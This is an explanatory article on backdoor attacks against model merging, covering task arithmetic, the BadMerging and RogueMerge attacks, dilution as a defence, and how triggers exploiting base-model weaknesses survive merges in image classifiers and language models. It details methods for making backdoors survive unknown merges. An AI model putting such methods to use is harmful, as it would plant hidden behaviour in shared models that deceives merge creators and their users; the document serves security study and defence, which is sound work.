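# What the author of a backdoored model can know about how it will be merged, and how much that matters

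## What the uploader of a model does not control in a merge

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks into one network, usually without further training. The weights are the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers rarely train such a network from scratch. They take a base model, which an organisation has already trained on a large, general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it a little further on data for one task, such as answering medical questions or recognising traffic signs. Many developers publish the result on platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download it. Someone who wants a single model with several of these skills can merge the published models by doing arithmetic on their weights, using little or none of the original developers' data.

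The merge creator, the person or team that selects the models and merges them, often knows little about where those models came from. One of them may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. The attacker who uploads such a model also lacks information, because the merge creator decides which other models to include, how much weight each one gets and which rule combines them. Researchers disagree about whether the attacker's ignorance protects merge creators, and part of the disagreement is about what exactly the attacker does not know.

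### The merging equation

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its base model. Adding the whole task vector to the base model restores the fine-tuned model, and adding a fraction of it moves the base model part of the way there. Adding several task vectors gives a model with several skills. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from eight image classification tasks, the merged models kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. With all eight task vectors available, the best merged model kept 91.2 percent.

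In general form, a merge is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i} \lambda_i \, \Delta_i$$

where $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the weights of the base model, $\Delta_i$ for the task vector of model $i$, and $\lambda_i$ for its merging coefficient, the number by which the merge creator multiplies that task vector before adding it. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, which they present as the first backdoor attack designed for merging, wrote the attacker's contribution as a term of its own:

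$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_{\text{att}} \, \Delta_{\text{att}} + \sum_{i \neq \text{att}} \lambda_i \, \Delta_i$$

The attacker chooses only one quantity on the right-hand side, $\Delta_{\text{att}}$. The merge creator or the merging algorithm sets $\lambda_{\text{att}}$. The final sum comes from the partner models, which are the other models in the merge. Other people trained them, and the merge creator picked them. The attacker did not choose the base model either, but can usually download it.

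Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, the attacker's fine-tuning moves it to 0.70, and a partner's moves it to 0.40. The two task vectors hold +0.20 and −0.10 at that position. With a coefficient of 0.3 for both, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. The attacker built and tested the backdoor with the weight at 0.70, a value the merged model never has. The same happens at every other weight that fine-tuning changed.

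*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from merged models, further splits the attacker's task vector into a part for the ordinary task and a part for the backdoor. The merging coefficient multiplies both, so a merge creator who gives an unfamiliar model a low coefficient shrinks the backdoor part along with the part that made the model worth including.

### Where the coefficients come from

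Ilharco and colleagues' Task Arithmetic multiplies the sum of the task vectors by a single coefficient. They chose its value by testing the merged model on validation data kept out of training. The *BadMerging* experiments fix it at 0.3, whatever the number of models. Simple averaging sets the coefficient to one divided by the number of models, so each model's weight is a half in a merge of two and a tenth in a merge of ten.

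*TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced TIES, an algorithm for merging models that change the same weight in opposite directions. TIES first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes the remaining steps. For each weight, the algorithm totals the positive and negative changes separately, keeps the direction with the larger total, averages only the changes in that direction, and multiplies the average by a coefficient.

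Other algorithms derive the coefficients from data. AdaMerging gives each layer of each task vector its own coefficient and adjusts them until the merged model makes confident predictions on unlabelled examples. RegMean calculates its coefficients from the original models' internal activations, so that the merged model's activations stay close to them.

Under these rules, the attacker's unknowns depend on one another. Under simple averaging, an attacker who does not know how many partner models there will be does not know the coefficient either. Under TIES, the partners can cancel the attacker's change to a weight entirely if their combined changes to it are larger and have the opposite sign. Under AdaMerging, the coefficient depends on examples that only the merge creator has.

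### Backdoors in a merged model

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that activates it. In the image experiments of *BadMerging*, the trigger is a small patch covering 1 or 1.5 percent of the picture, and the attacker wants the model to assign any picture with the patch to one chosen category, the target class. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question in language models. The two papers share three authors, including the first, so they are not independent. In *RogueMerge*, the trigger is the invented word "GoodMagic", placed somewhere in a prompt, and the backdoored model answers with a fixed web address. Without the trigger, a backdoored model should perform about as well as a clean one, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

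Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For image classifiers, this is the share of test images with the trigger patch that the model assigns to the target class. For the *RogueMerge* backdoor, it is the share of prompts with the trigger word whose output contains the exact target text. The merged model's rate is the one that matters for merging, because even a 100 percent rate on the uploaded model alone does not show how well the backdoor works after the merge.

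*BadMerging* also distinguishes attacks by whose task they target. An on-task attack targets the task for which the attacker trained the uploaded model, while an off-task attack targets a task that a partner model supplies. In the paper's example, the attacker uploads a model for CIFAR100, a standard set of pictures in a hundred everyday categories. Making the merged model label patched pictures from that set as "aquarium fish" would be an on-task attack. Making it read a patched 120 km/h speed limit sign as a stop sign would be an off-task attack, because the ability to read road signs comes from someone else's model. For an off-task attack, the attacker needs the name of the target class and a few pictures of it, five in the experiments. Someone must also use the merged model on a task in which stop signs occur, and the uploader cannot arrange that.

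*RogueMerge* makes a similar distinction for language models. It tests triggers in prompts from the attacker's own domain, which is general instruction following by default, and in prompts from domains that the other models in the merge supplied, such as mathematics and medicine.

### What the two papers assume

*BadMerging* covers two scenarios in its threat model, the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the first, the attacker publishes a backdoored model on an open platform and shows that it outperforms competing models at some task. A merge creator who wants that skill then downloads it along with other models. In the second, several parties, such as companies, agree to build a merged model together. Each contributes a model trained on its own private data, and one party hides a backdoor in its contribution.

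The paper assumes the attacker has the same lack of knowledge in both scenarios, though the situations differ. A company in a joint project can count on its model being included, and would plausibly know its partners, what their models do and which base model they have all agreed on. An anonymous uploader to an open platform can't count on any of that. Assuming complete ignorance is therefore cautious for the joint project, but it might be accurate for the open platform.

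*RogueMerge* considers only the open-platform setting. Its motivating example is a Japanese-language mathematics model, whose developers selected community models on Hugging Face for their skill in Japanese and in mathematical reasoning and then merged them. The table lists each paper's assumptions about what an uploader does not control. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights.

| What the attacker does not control | Zhang and colleagues, *BadMerging* | Zhang and colleagues, *RogueMerge* |
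|---|---|---|
| Whether the merge creator selects the model | Assumes selection; exactly one model comes from the attacker | Assumes selection of one malicious model; a useful model for a popular task improves the odds |
| Number and tasks of the partner models | No knowledge of the other tasks; for an off-task attack, one class name and a few pictures | No knowledge of their number or identity; no access to their data or task vectors |
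| Merging coefficients | No knowledge, except that they lie between 0 and 1 | No knowledge of the actual values; the attacker trains with values from a "common range" |
| Merging algorithm | No knowledge; tests on six algorithms | No knowledge; the attacker trains with the plain weighted sum; tests on six algorithms |
| Exact base checkpoint | All models start from the same pre-trained model, which the attacker has | Known base model and same architecture; one test with partners from a different checkpoint |
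| Processing before or after the merge | No part in the attacker's assumptions; separate tests of existing defences | The defender can examine and repair models; tests of clipping, fine-tuning, distillation and pruning |

On the first row, both papers make an assumption that favors the attacker, because every success rate they report is for merges that already contain the malicious model. The chance that a given upload does harm is that rate multiplied by the chance that the model is selected, which neither paper estimates. The chance of selection can be small. In one experiment, Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face for models to add to their own text classifiers and found 427 compatible checkpoints. For each of four tasks, they tried all 427 task vectors and kept the checkpoint and coefficient that did best on held-out data, so at most four of the 427 uploads could have ended up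 in the results. An uploader can improve the chance of selection by publishing a good model, but the choice also depends on the merge creator's own classifier and validation data.

In the other rows, an attacker with "no knowledge" still has the full weights of the base model. Adding task vectors requires models with the same architecture, and both papers assume that those models also share a base model, so anyone who fine-tunes a model for merging starts with its weights. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), a study that treats backdoors themselves as task vectors, identifies this access, which every merge requires, as the root of the threat. With the base model and the malicious task vector, the attacker can compute $\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \Delta_{\text{att}}$ for any coefficient and test the backdoor on the result. This test leaves out only the partners' sum. Both attacks build on it. *BadMerging*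 makes the trigger work at both ends of the range of coefficients and in between, while *RogueMerge* trains against many sampled coefficients and simulated disturbance from partners.

The assumption that the attacker knows the base model is less reliable for language models than for the image models. Several checkpoints of one language model can circulate under similar names, some further trained by third parties, and *RogueMerge* concedes that an attacker cannot verify which one the merge creator uses.

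In the image experiments, the attacker also knows something about the partners' models. These experiments use CLIP, a type of model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the written names of the possible classes. Developers who fine-tune CLIP for merging commonly leave the part that processes text unchanged, and *BadMerging* assumes that all of them do. The attacker then knows how every partner's model represents the words "stop sign" without having seen any of those models, which helps considerably in attacking a task the attacker has never trained on.

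The uploader also does not control the merging coefficients. Knowing that they lie between 0 and 1 helps an attacker very little. Knowing a "common range" helps more, though *RogueMerge* describes sampling from it as a heuristic and not a requirement. The paper tests the finished attack with coefficients from 0.25 to 0.4, which it calls the practical range. It argues that merge creators rarely use a value like 0.1 because the model would then contribute too little of its skill. This is reasonable for Task Arithmetic with a handful of models, but not for simple averaging, where ten models receive exactly 0.1 each.

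### The contrast with federated learning

Before merging became common, researchers had studied a similar problem in federated learning, a way of training one shared model on data that never leave the participants' devices. In each training round, a central server sends the current shared model to a random subset of participants, each of them trains it on private data and returns the changes, and the server averages the changes into a new shared model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that a single malicious participant can plant a backdoor in the shared model through the changes it returns.

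Their attacker, too, does not control the rule for combining the changes, the training of the honest participants, or the rounds in which the server calls on a given device. But the attacker receives the current shared model at the start of the round, and so knows the weights from which everyone else starts. Late in training, the honest changes also largely cancel each other out, so the attacker can solve the averaging formula for the submission that will replace the shared model with a backdoored one. That submission is the malicious change multiplied by $n/\eta$, where $n$ is the total number of participants and $\eta$ is a step size that the server sets. This factor was 100 in both of the paper's main experiments. An attacker who does not know $n$ and $\eta$ can raise the factor from round to round and measure each time how well the backdoor works in the new shared model. With the right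 factor, one submission in one round brought the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100 percent, whereas training on poisoned data without the multiplication achieved nothing in a single round.

An attacker who uploads a model for merging gets no such feedback. They upload once, have no draft of the merge to measure, and learn how well the backdoor worked only if the merge creator later makes the merged model available. They also have no reason to expect the other models' task vectors to cancel out, since each carries a skill the merge creator wants to keep.

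An uploader who expects a coefficient of 0.3 could also multiply the malicious changes by enlarging the task vector about threefold. But people can download and test the uploaded model on its own, so the threat model in *BadMerging* requires it to match a clean model's accuracy before any merge. Attackers in federated learning often don't face that test, because many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the combined changes, so nobody can examine an individual submission.

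*BadMerging* draws the same contrast but overstates it by saying that attackers in federated learning have access to honest participants' gradients (their individual training updates). The attacker in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper sees only the shared model. That attacker differs from the uploader in being able to observe, adjust and try again.

The uploader has one advantage over an attacker in federated training, because a merged model usually receives no further training. A backdoor that survives the merge stays at full strength until someone fine-tunes the model or stops using it. Federated training continues after the attack, and the honest participants' later changes gradually overwrite the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may vanish over the rounds for this reason, and describes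 groups of malicious participants who keep resubmitting their backdoors. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, even a fairly poor backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds after a single submission, though it did fade.

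## The case that not knowing the merge defeats the attacker

An uploader gets one attempt and no feedback, so the backdoor has to work in a merged model its author has never seen. There is good reason to expect it to fail, because training fits the backdoor to the weights of the uploaded model, and merging then shrinks the attacker's changes and mixes them with changes from models the attacker doesn't know. Merging also affects the uploaded model's ordinary skill, but the merge creator has a reason to preserve that skill and can test it on validation data and adjust the coefficients until it survives, whereas nobody does this for the backdoor.

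Part of the skill is also present in the base model before any fine-tuning. In the *BadMerging* experiments, the base model classified 59 percent of the test pictures correctly across six tasks, and merging raised this to 77 percent. A base model does not respond to an arbitrary trigger, so the backdoor's whole effect has to come from whatever is left of the attacker's task vector.

### A worked example of dilution

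Suppose a classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. On a certain picture, the trigger must add 6 points to the target class's score for that class to win. In the uploaded model the trigger adds 10, so the backdoor works with 4 points to spare. If the effect is proportional to the merging coefficient $\lambda$, the backdoor works in the merged model only when

$$10\,\lambda \geq 6, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda \geq 0.6.$$

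At a coefficient of 0.3, the trigger adds 3 points and the attack fails. In a simple average of six models it adds 10/6, or about 1.7. Even in an average of two it adds only 5, which is still too few. The backdoor would have to add 20 points in the uploaded model to succeed at 0.3, and 36 to succeed in the average of six.

Ordinary training does not produce such a surplus. Once the target class scores well above the others, the training error is close to zero, so training pushes the score up less and less. The attacker could create the surplus by enlarging the whole task vector, but the uploaded model might then fail ordinary accuracy tests.

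The partner models affect the other side of the inequality, which is how many points the trigger must add. A partner trained on the same task would strengthen the correct class, so the trigger might have to add 8 points instead of 6. At a coefficient of 0.3, the backdoor would then need about 27 points in the uploaded model. A partner trained on something unrelated might hardly change the requirement.

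Real networks are not linear in their weights, so the example can understate or overstate how much merging weakens the backdoor. Because each layer works on the output of the one before it, a part of the backdoor that depends on changes in two successive layers acting together shrinks to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, at a coefficient of 0.3. But a network's response can also level off, so that half the change produces nearly the whole effect. And because every input has its own threshold, the attack success rate usually falls gradually as the coefficient shrinks.

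In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues show an image with a trigger that the model assigns to the target class at merging coefficients of 0 and 1 but not at 0.3, because the boundary of the class is curved. If the score were linear in the coefficient, the target class would win everywhere between the two extremes. So an attacker who tests only the extremes cannot assume that the attack will work at the values between them.

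### Merging as a way to remove backdoors

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) gave the first substantial evidence for dilution in *Here's a Free Lunch*, which proposed it as a defence. They suggested that anyone who distrusts a downloaded language model could average its weights with those of a few other models for the same task. Developers already merge models to improve performance, so they would get the extra security without extra work, which is the "free lunch" of the title.

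Most of their experiments use BERT-base, a small language model that developers often fine-tune to classify text. For each of four datasets, they trained one clean model and five backdoored ones, altering 20 percent of the training examples for the backdoored ones. They then merged the models by simple averaging. The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The attacker wants the model to label reviews containing the trigger as negative.

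| Attack and trigger | Backdoored model alone | Average with one clean model | Average of all six models | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet: rare letter strings such as "cf" | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent: one fixed sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic: an unusual sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS: certain synonym replacements | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
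| BITE: several words linked to the target label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column shows how often a clean model mislabels the same reviews, which happens partly because inserting a trigger can garble the text. No defence of this kind can be expected to do much better than that. The 47.5 percent for BITE is only about six points above the clean model's error. Across all four datasets, the average success rate fell from about 95 percent to 26 percent, compared with 20 percent for clean models. Accuracy on ordinary film reviews did not fall.

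Five of the six models in the large merge contained backdoors, each with a different trigger. Leaving out the one clean model raised BadNet's attack success rate only from 12.7 to 17.3 percent. Arora and colleagues explain that each backdoor is outnumbered by models that do not share it. By the same reasoning, the protection should weaken if two of the models have the same backdoor, which could happen if one attacker uploads several models or two developers unknowingly train on the same poisoned public dataset. The paper does not test this case.

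Merging also weakened backdoors in larger models, cutting BadNet's success rate on the film reviews to 7 percent in Llama2-7B and 5 percent in Mistral-7B. In a separate test, the researchers used backdoored language models from a public competition on detecting such attacks. These models produced a harmful text chosen by the attacker on 98.5 percent of prompts with the trigger. Averaging with a single clean model cut this to 2 percent.

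Merging with one clean model did not always stop the attack, however. When the researchers merged the backdoored film-review model with a clean model trained on IMDB, also a collection of film reviews, BadNet still succeeded 99.5 percent of the time and InsertSent 99.4 percent. With a clean model trained on Amazon product reviews instead, the figures were 78.0 and 23.9 percent. The attacker's coefficient was one half in both merges, so the coefficient alone cannot explain the difference. Merging the backdoored model with all three clean models, trained on IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, lowered the success rate to 13.1 percent for BadNet and 5.1 percent for InsertSent.

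Training length also mattered. A backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data kept a success rate of 67.3 percent after a merge with a clean model trained for three. Longer training probably moves the weights further from the base model, which gives the attacker's changes a larger share of the average. An uploader can train for longer without knowing anything about the merge. But when the researchers averaged all six models with randomly chosen training lengths, the success rates returned to roughly the clean model's level.

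The test closest to an open platform used eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face whose training data the researchers did not know. They merged a backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs, and the attack again succeeded much less often than it did on the backdoored model alone.

All of this requires the partners to perform the same task as the backdoored model, which Arora and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. A partner that performs the same task has learned the right answers to the inputs that the attacker wants the merged model to get wrong. Someone who merges models to combine different skills may include only one model for each task, in which case no other model in the merge counteracts the backdoor as directly. The paper also describes a deliberate defence, in which someone chooses partners to dilute a suspect model, whereas a merge creator who suspects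 nothing chooses them for other reasons.

### Ordinary backdoors in merges of different tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran the missing test on image classifiers later in 2024. Before presenting their own attack in *BadMerging*, they tried four older ones that don't account for merging. The attacker's model classified everyday pictures from CIFAR100, and the five models merged with it classified cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets.

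The simplest attack, BadNets, pastes a fixed patch onto some training pictures and labels them as the target class. Its success rate was 100 percent in the uploaded model and 4.99 percent after a Task Arithmetic merge with a coefficient of 0.3. With the other four algorithms in this test, it was between 1.2 and 3.8 percent. A clean merged model assigned 0.18 percent of patched pictures to the target class, so a trace of the backdoor survived merging, but too little to be useful to most attackers.

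The best of the older attacks was Dynamic Backdoor, which adjusts the appearance of the patch during training. It reached 20.88 percent under Task Arithmetic and 28.29 percent under AdaMerging, its highest result. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which puts all existing attacks below 20 percent. When the target belonged to a partner's task, Dynamic Backdoor never exceeded 2.5 percent.

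Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the coefficient by varying the attacker's coefficient in the merged model and examining the features of pictures with the trigger. Features are the numbers the network uses to represent a picture just before comparing it with the class names. At a coefficient of 1, the features formed a tight cluster that the model classified as the target class, even with the partners' changes present. As the coefficient fell, the features drifted away from the cluster, and at 0 they were scattered according to what each picture showed. In these merges of unrelated tasks, the partners' changes did little to the backdoor by themselves, and most of the damage came from scaling down the attacker's changes.

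For language models, *RogueMerge* reports an even sharper drop. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions and to answer any prompt containing the trigger word with the fixed web address. The backdoor worked on 100 percent of prompts in the uploaded model. After they merged it with models for mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine, the success rate was 0 percent under all four merging algorithms in the main comparison, on both the attacker's type of prompt and the partner models' types.

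Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the way language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so small disturbances add up. If the target text has five tokens and the merged model has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it produces the complete text 59 percent of the time. At 50 percent per token, it does so about 3 percent of the time. The test counts only exact matches, so a merged model that began the address correctly and then got a token wrong would score zero.

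Less specific manipulation survived somewhat better in the same experiments. The researchers also used plain fine-tuning, with no trigger, to make a model comply more readily with harmful requests in general. After a Task Arithmetic merge, the model gave unsafe answers to 41.7 percent of harmful prompts from outside the attacker's training data, compared with 18.3 percent for a clean merge. On prompts similar to the training data, the rates were almost the same, at 4 percent for the manipulated merge and 3 percent for the clean one. The dilution argument is thus strongest for a backdoor that must produce one precise output.

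One result goes against the pattern. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a standard merge of a model fine-tuned on clean data with one fine-tuned on backdoored data. The merged model kept an attack success rate of 83 percent and had 92 percent accuracy on clean inputs. Both this merge and the one in which Arora and colleagues saw BadNet survive at 99.5 percent involved only two models. With so few models, each usually keeps a large share of its changes, and ordinary backdoors can survive the merge.

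### Attackers who had not prepared for a merge

Some researchers used merging as a defence. *BadJudge* (2025), a study of backdoors in language models that grade other models' answers, includes an equal average of two models among its countermeasures. Other researchers tried to build backdoors that would survive merging, in *BadMerging* for image classifiers, and in *Merge Hijacking* (2025) and *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) for language models.

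The failed backdoors do not isolate the effect of not knowing the merge, because BadNets, InsertSent and the plainly fine-tuned LLaMA model were all built as if the uploaded model would be the final one. Their failure is good evidence that attacks which ignore merging usually do badly in merges of several models. These experiments provide very little evidence about an attacker who expects a merge but knows none of its details. Arora and colleagues did include one backdoor designed to outlast later changes to the model, RIPPLEs, and merging removed it too. But RIPPLEs was designed to survive further fine-tuning, which does not scale down the attacker's changes the way a merge does.

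The linear example suggests two ways to prepare. An attacker who doesn't know whether the coefficient will be 0.3 or one sixth can use a backdoor that adds 36 points, which works in both cases, provided the uploaded model still behaves normally without the trigger. The attacker can also try to lower the 6 points that the backdoor has to supply, by choosing a trigger that even a clean model tends to associate with the target class. The merge coefficient shrinks the changes to the weights but not the trigger, which the attacker adds to the input after the merge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why Dynamic Backdoor, with its adjusted patch, did better than the other older attacks.

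## The case that a backdoor can work whatever the merge: image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues found that older attacks failed because they worked only when the attacker's coefficient was close to 1. They set out to build a backdoor that works at every value between 0 and 1, so that the attacker doesn't have to predict the coefficient. The attacker cannot see the merged model at any of these values but can approximate it at 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is nearly enough to build such a backdoor.

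### The two ends of the range

If $P$ is the sum of the partners' scaled task vectors and $\lambda$ is the attacker's coefficient, the merged model is $\theta_{\text{base}} + P + \lambda \, \Delta_{\text{att}}$. When $\lambda$ is 0, the merged model is $\theta_{\text{base}} + P$ and contains nothing from the attacker. The attacker doesn't know $P$, so the attack uses the public base model in place of $\theta_{\text{base}} + P$. This assumes that the partners' changes hardly affect how the model treats pictures from the attacker's task. In support, Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between task vectors for different tasks, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.042, so training on cars and training on satellite images change the weights in almost unrelated directions.

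Changes to the weights in unrelated directions can still have related effects on the output. But Ilharco and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving a base model's weights towards those of a fine-tuned model improved accuracy on the fine-tuned task and preserved it on unrelated tasks. That evidence comes from ordinary pictures, whereas an attacker chooses a trigger because the model handles it badly. Small changes to the weights might matter more for pictures that contain the trigger.

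The assumption clearly fails when the partners' models were trained on the same task as the attacker's. For such merges, the attacker fine-tunes a clean model for the task and uses it in place of the base model, because it should resemble the partners' models.

At a coefficient of 1, the merged model is $\theta_{\text{base}} + P + \Delta_{\text{att}}$, which the attacker approximates with their own model, $\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{att}}$. None of the partners' training involved the trigger, so the attacker's changes should determine how the merged model classifies pictures that contain it. Few merge creators would use a coefficient as high as 1, but the attacker needs that value only as the upper end of the range.

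For coefficients between the two ends, the argument relies on the fact that the features of a picture with the trigger move gradually from one position to the other as the coefficient changes. If the model assigns the picture to the target class at both ends, it will probably do so in between too.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the same regularity outside the study of backdoors. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, they blended the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base model on different tasks. At each layer, the blended model's features were often approximately equal to the same blend of the two models' features. They conjecture that networks fine-tuned from a common starting point behave roughly like linear maps from weights to features.

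The relationship is only approximate, and *From Parameters to Feature Space* contains a limit on the error. Take two models whose weights differ by $\delta$, and a third model that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from one to the other. The distance between its features and the straight-line blend of the two models' features is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,H\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

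where $H$ is an upper limit on how sharply the features curve as the weights change. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0 at both ends and reaches its maximum of 0.25 in the middle. At 0.3, the usual coefficient in Task Arithmetic, it is already 0.21, so an attacker who can test only the ends is most uncertain about roughly the coefficients that merge creators use.

The two ends of the attacker's path differ by exactly $\Delta_{\text{att}}$, so the partners don't affect the distance $\lVert\delta\rVert$, although they can still affect the curvature. Because the formula squares this distance, doubling the length of the attacker's task vector quadruples the possible error. Enlarging the whole task vector so that the backdoor survives a small coefficient therefore makes the merged model harder to predict. The formula doesn't give the actual error for a real network, because nobody knows $H$ precisely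 for a model of this size.

### Why success at both ends is not enough

When the trigger works at both ends but not at 0.3, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the curved boundary of the target class. A region with a curved edge, such as a crescent, can contain two points but not the whole straight line between them.

Their explanation needs refining, because CLIP's scores are linear in the picture's features. CLIP scores a class by multiplying the features by a fixed set of numbers that represents the class name and adding up the products. The region of features in which one class wins therefore has flat sides, and a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. If the trigger works at both ends and fails between them, the features must have left the straight line. In the space of weights, however, the boundary between where the trigger works and where it fails is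 curved.

For example, suppose that only one rival class matters, and that with the trigger present, the target class leads it by 1 point at a coefficient of 0 and by 4 points at a coefficient of 1. On a straight line, the lead at 0.3 would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 points. If the bend in the path lowers the lead by 2.5 points there, the rival class scores higher and the attack fails.

To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues train the attacker's model on blended features. They run a picture with the trigger through both the base model and the attacker's model, mix the two sets of features in varying proportions, and adjust the attacker's model until the mixture is also classified as the target class. The mixtures imitate merges with different coefficients, and the attacker can produce them without a partner model.

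Training on mixtures probably helps by creating the surplus that ordinary backdoor training does not. A mixture that comes mostly from the base model is harder to push into the target class, so training on mixtures keeps raising the lead at the attacker's end. If that lead rises from 4 to 10 points in the example, the straight-line lead at 0.3 becomes 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 points, which stays positive after a loss of 2.5. The attacker cannot learn from the mixtures how the real path bends, because they lie on the straight line.

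### What the attack achieved

The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for Task Arithmetic merges of six models, with CIFAR100 as the attacker's task. The on-task target is "aquarium fish". The off-task target is "Acura RL", a class in Cars196, the car dataset that one of the partners trained on. The two middle rows each show results with one half of the attack left out.

| Attack | Uploaded model alone, on-task | Merged model, on-task | Merged model, off-task |
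|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, an older attack | 100 | 4.99 | 1.41 |
| Trigger that already works on the base model, without backdoor training | 0.45 | 18.2 | 48.35 |
| Blended training, without such a trigger | 100 | 21.76 | 6.58 |
| Full attack by Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 98.14 | 96.28 |

The two halves of the attack add up to about 40 percent on-task, yet the full attack exceeds 98 percent. This would make sense if each picture must reach some threshold score to be classified as the target class. A well-chosen trigger supplies part of that score and the trained weights supply another part, but for most pictures neither is enough alone.

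The backdoor also barely reduced the merged model's ordinary accuracy, which averaged 76.39 percent over the six tasks with the on-task backdoor and 76.51 percent in a clean merge. With the other four merging algorithms in this test, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 96 percent on-task and above 89 percent off-task.

The off-task result is more surprising because the attacker doesn't know the names of the other classes. To make a patched picture of a BMW count as an Acura RL, the trigger must raise the Acura's score above that of every other car class in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues replace the unknown class names with randomly chosen ones, most of which have nothing to do with cars. A trigger that makes a picture resemble an Acura RL more than it resembles hundreds of arbitrary things usually raises the Acura's score above those of the other cars too.

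This works less well when the actual competing classes closely resemble the target class. The success rate was 86.82 percent for another car in the same dataset, the Acura Integra Type R, compared with 99.96 percent for "forest", a satellite image class, and 99.06 percent for the stop sign.

An attacker also doesn't know which tasks the merged model will perform, but Zhang and colleagues found that one uploaded model can carry many backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class. The average success rate was 98.78 percent with five backdoors and 96.5 percent with fifteen, and accuracy changed little. An attacker can therefore prepare for many possible tasks, but must choose the target classes in advance.

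### How much of the weakness comes from the base model

To check whether the base model is a good stand-in at a coefficient of 0, Zhang and colleagues tried the on-task trigger on a merge of the five partners alone, with no malicious model. The merged model labelled 96.44 percent of the patched CIFAR100 pictures as "aquarium fish". The attacker had found the trigger using only the base model, and the changes from five unknown partners barely weakened it.

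When a clean CIFAR100 model was added to the merge, the success rate of the on-task trigger fell from 96.44 to 18.2 percent (second row of the table). The trigger's success rate on the clean CIFAR100 model alone was 0.45 percent.

These three figures suggest that the trigger exploits a weakness already in the base model, and that ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR100 repairs it. Even with a coefficient of 0.3, the clean model's changes remove most of the weakness. The attacker's model would then add the ability to classify CIFAR100 images without adding the repair. In a merge of different tasks, it is the only model for CIFAR100, so no other model supplies the repair. The full attack's 98.14 percent is only slightly above what the trigger achieved before the attacker's model was added.

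This undermines the dilution argument's premise that a base model does not respond to the trigger. The premise holds for an arbitrary patch but fails for a trigger that the attacker chose because the base model responds to it. Giving the attacker's model a small coefficient leaves the base model's own weaknesses in place.

The off-task attack depends more on the malicious model. Its trigger succeeded on 61.08 percent of patched car pictures when the merge included a clean car classifier and no model from the attacker. Adding a clean CIFAR100 model lowered the rate to 48.35 percent, and adding the malicious one raised it to 96.28 percent. An attacker whose upload is not selected could therefore still mislead the merged model on about three in five patched car pictures, knowing only the base model, the name of the target class and a few pictures of it.

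*From Parameters to Feature Space* repeats the off-task attack. The merged model assigned 98.42 percent of patched car pictures to the target class, but the partner's car classifier already did so for 79.31 percent before any merge. That classifier was only 64 percent accurate on ordinary car pictures, so its fine-tuning may have left much of the base model's weakness in place. The trigger also changed the merged model's predictions on the five tasks the attacker had not targeted, for about 70 percent of pictures on average, though not necessarily to a class the attacker chose.

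*Backdoor Vectors* calls a trigger inherent if the attacker finds it by searching for weaknesses in the base model, and injected if it is a fixed pattern that works only because the attacker trained the uploaded model to respond to it. The researchers tested both kinds in merges made entirely of clean models. Injected triggers had no effect. Inherent triggers worked, and adding more models for other tasks did not stop them, but adding more clean models for the attacked task weakened them.

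They also compared how the attacks change the weights. They define a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. The cosine similarity between backdoor vectors was 0.60 for the attack by Zhang and colleagues and 0.39 for BadNets on CIFAR100, and 0.72 and 0.47 on ImageNet100. Attacks that start from the base model's weaknesses thus resemble one another more than attacks with arbitrary patches do. The researchers take this as a sign of shared structure and use it in a defence. The similarity would also fit the idea that the malicious model mainly leaves out a repair, because every such backdoor vector would then contain roughly the same missing repair.

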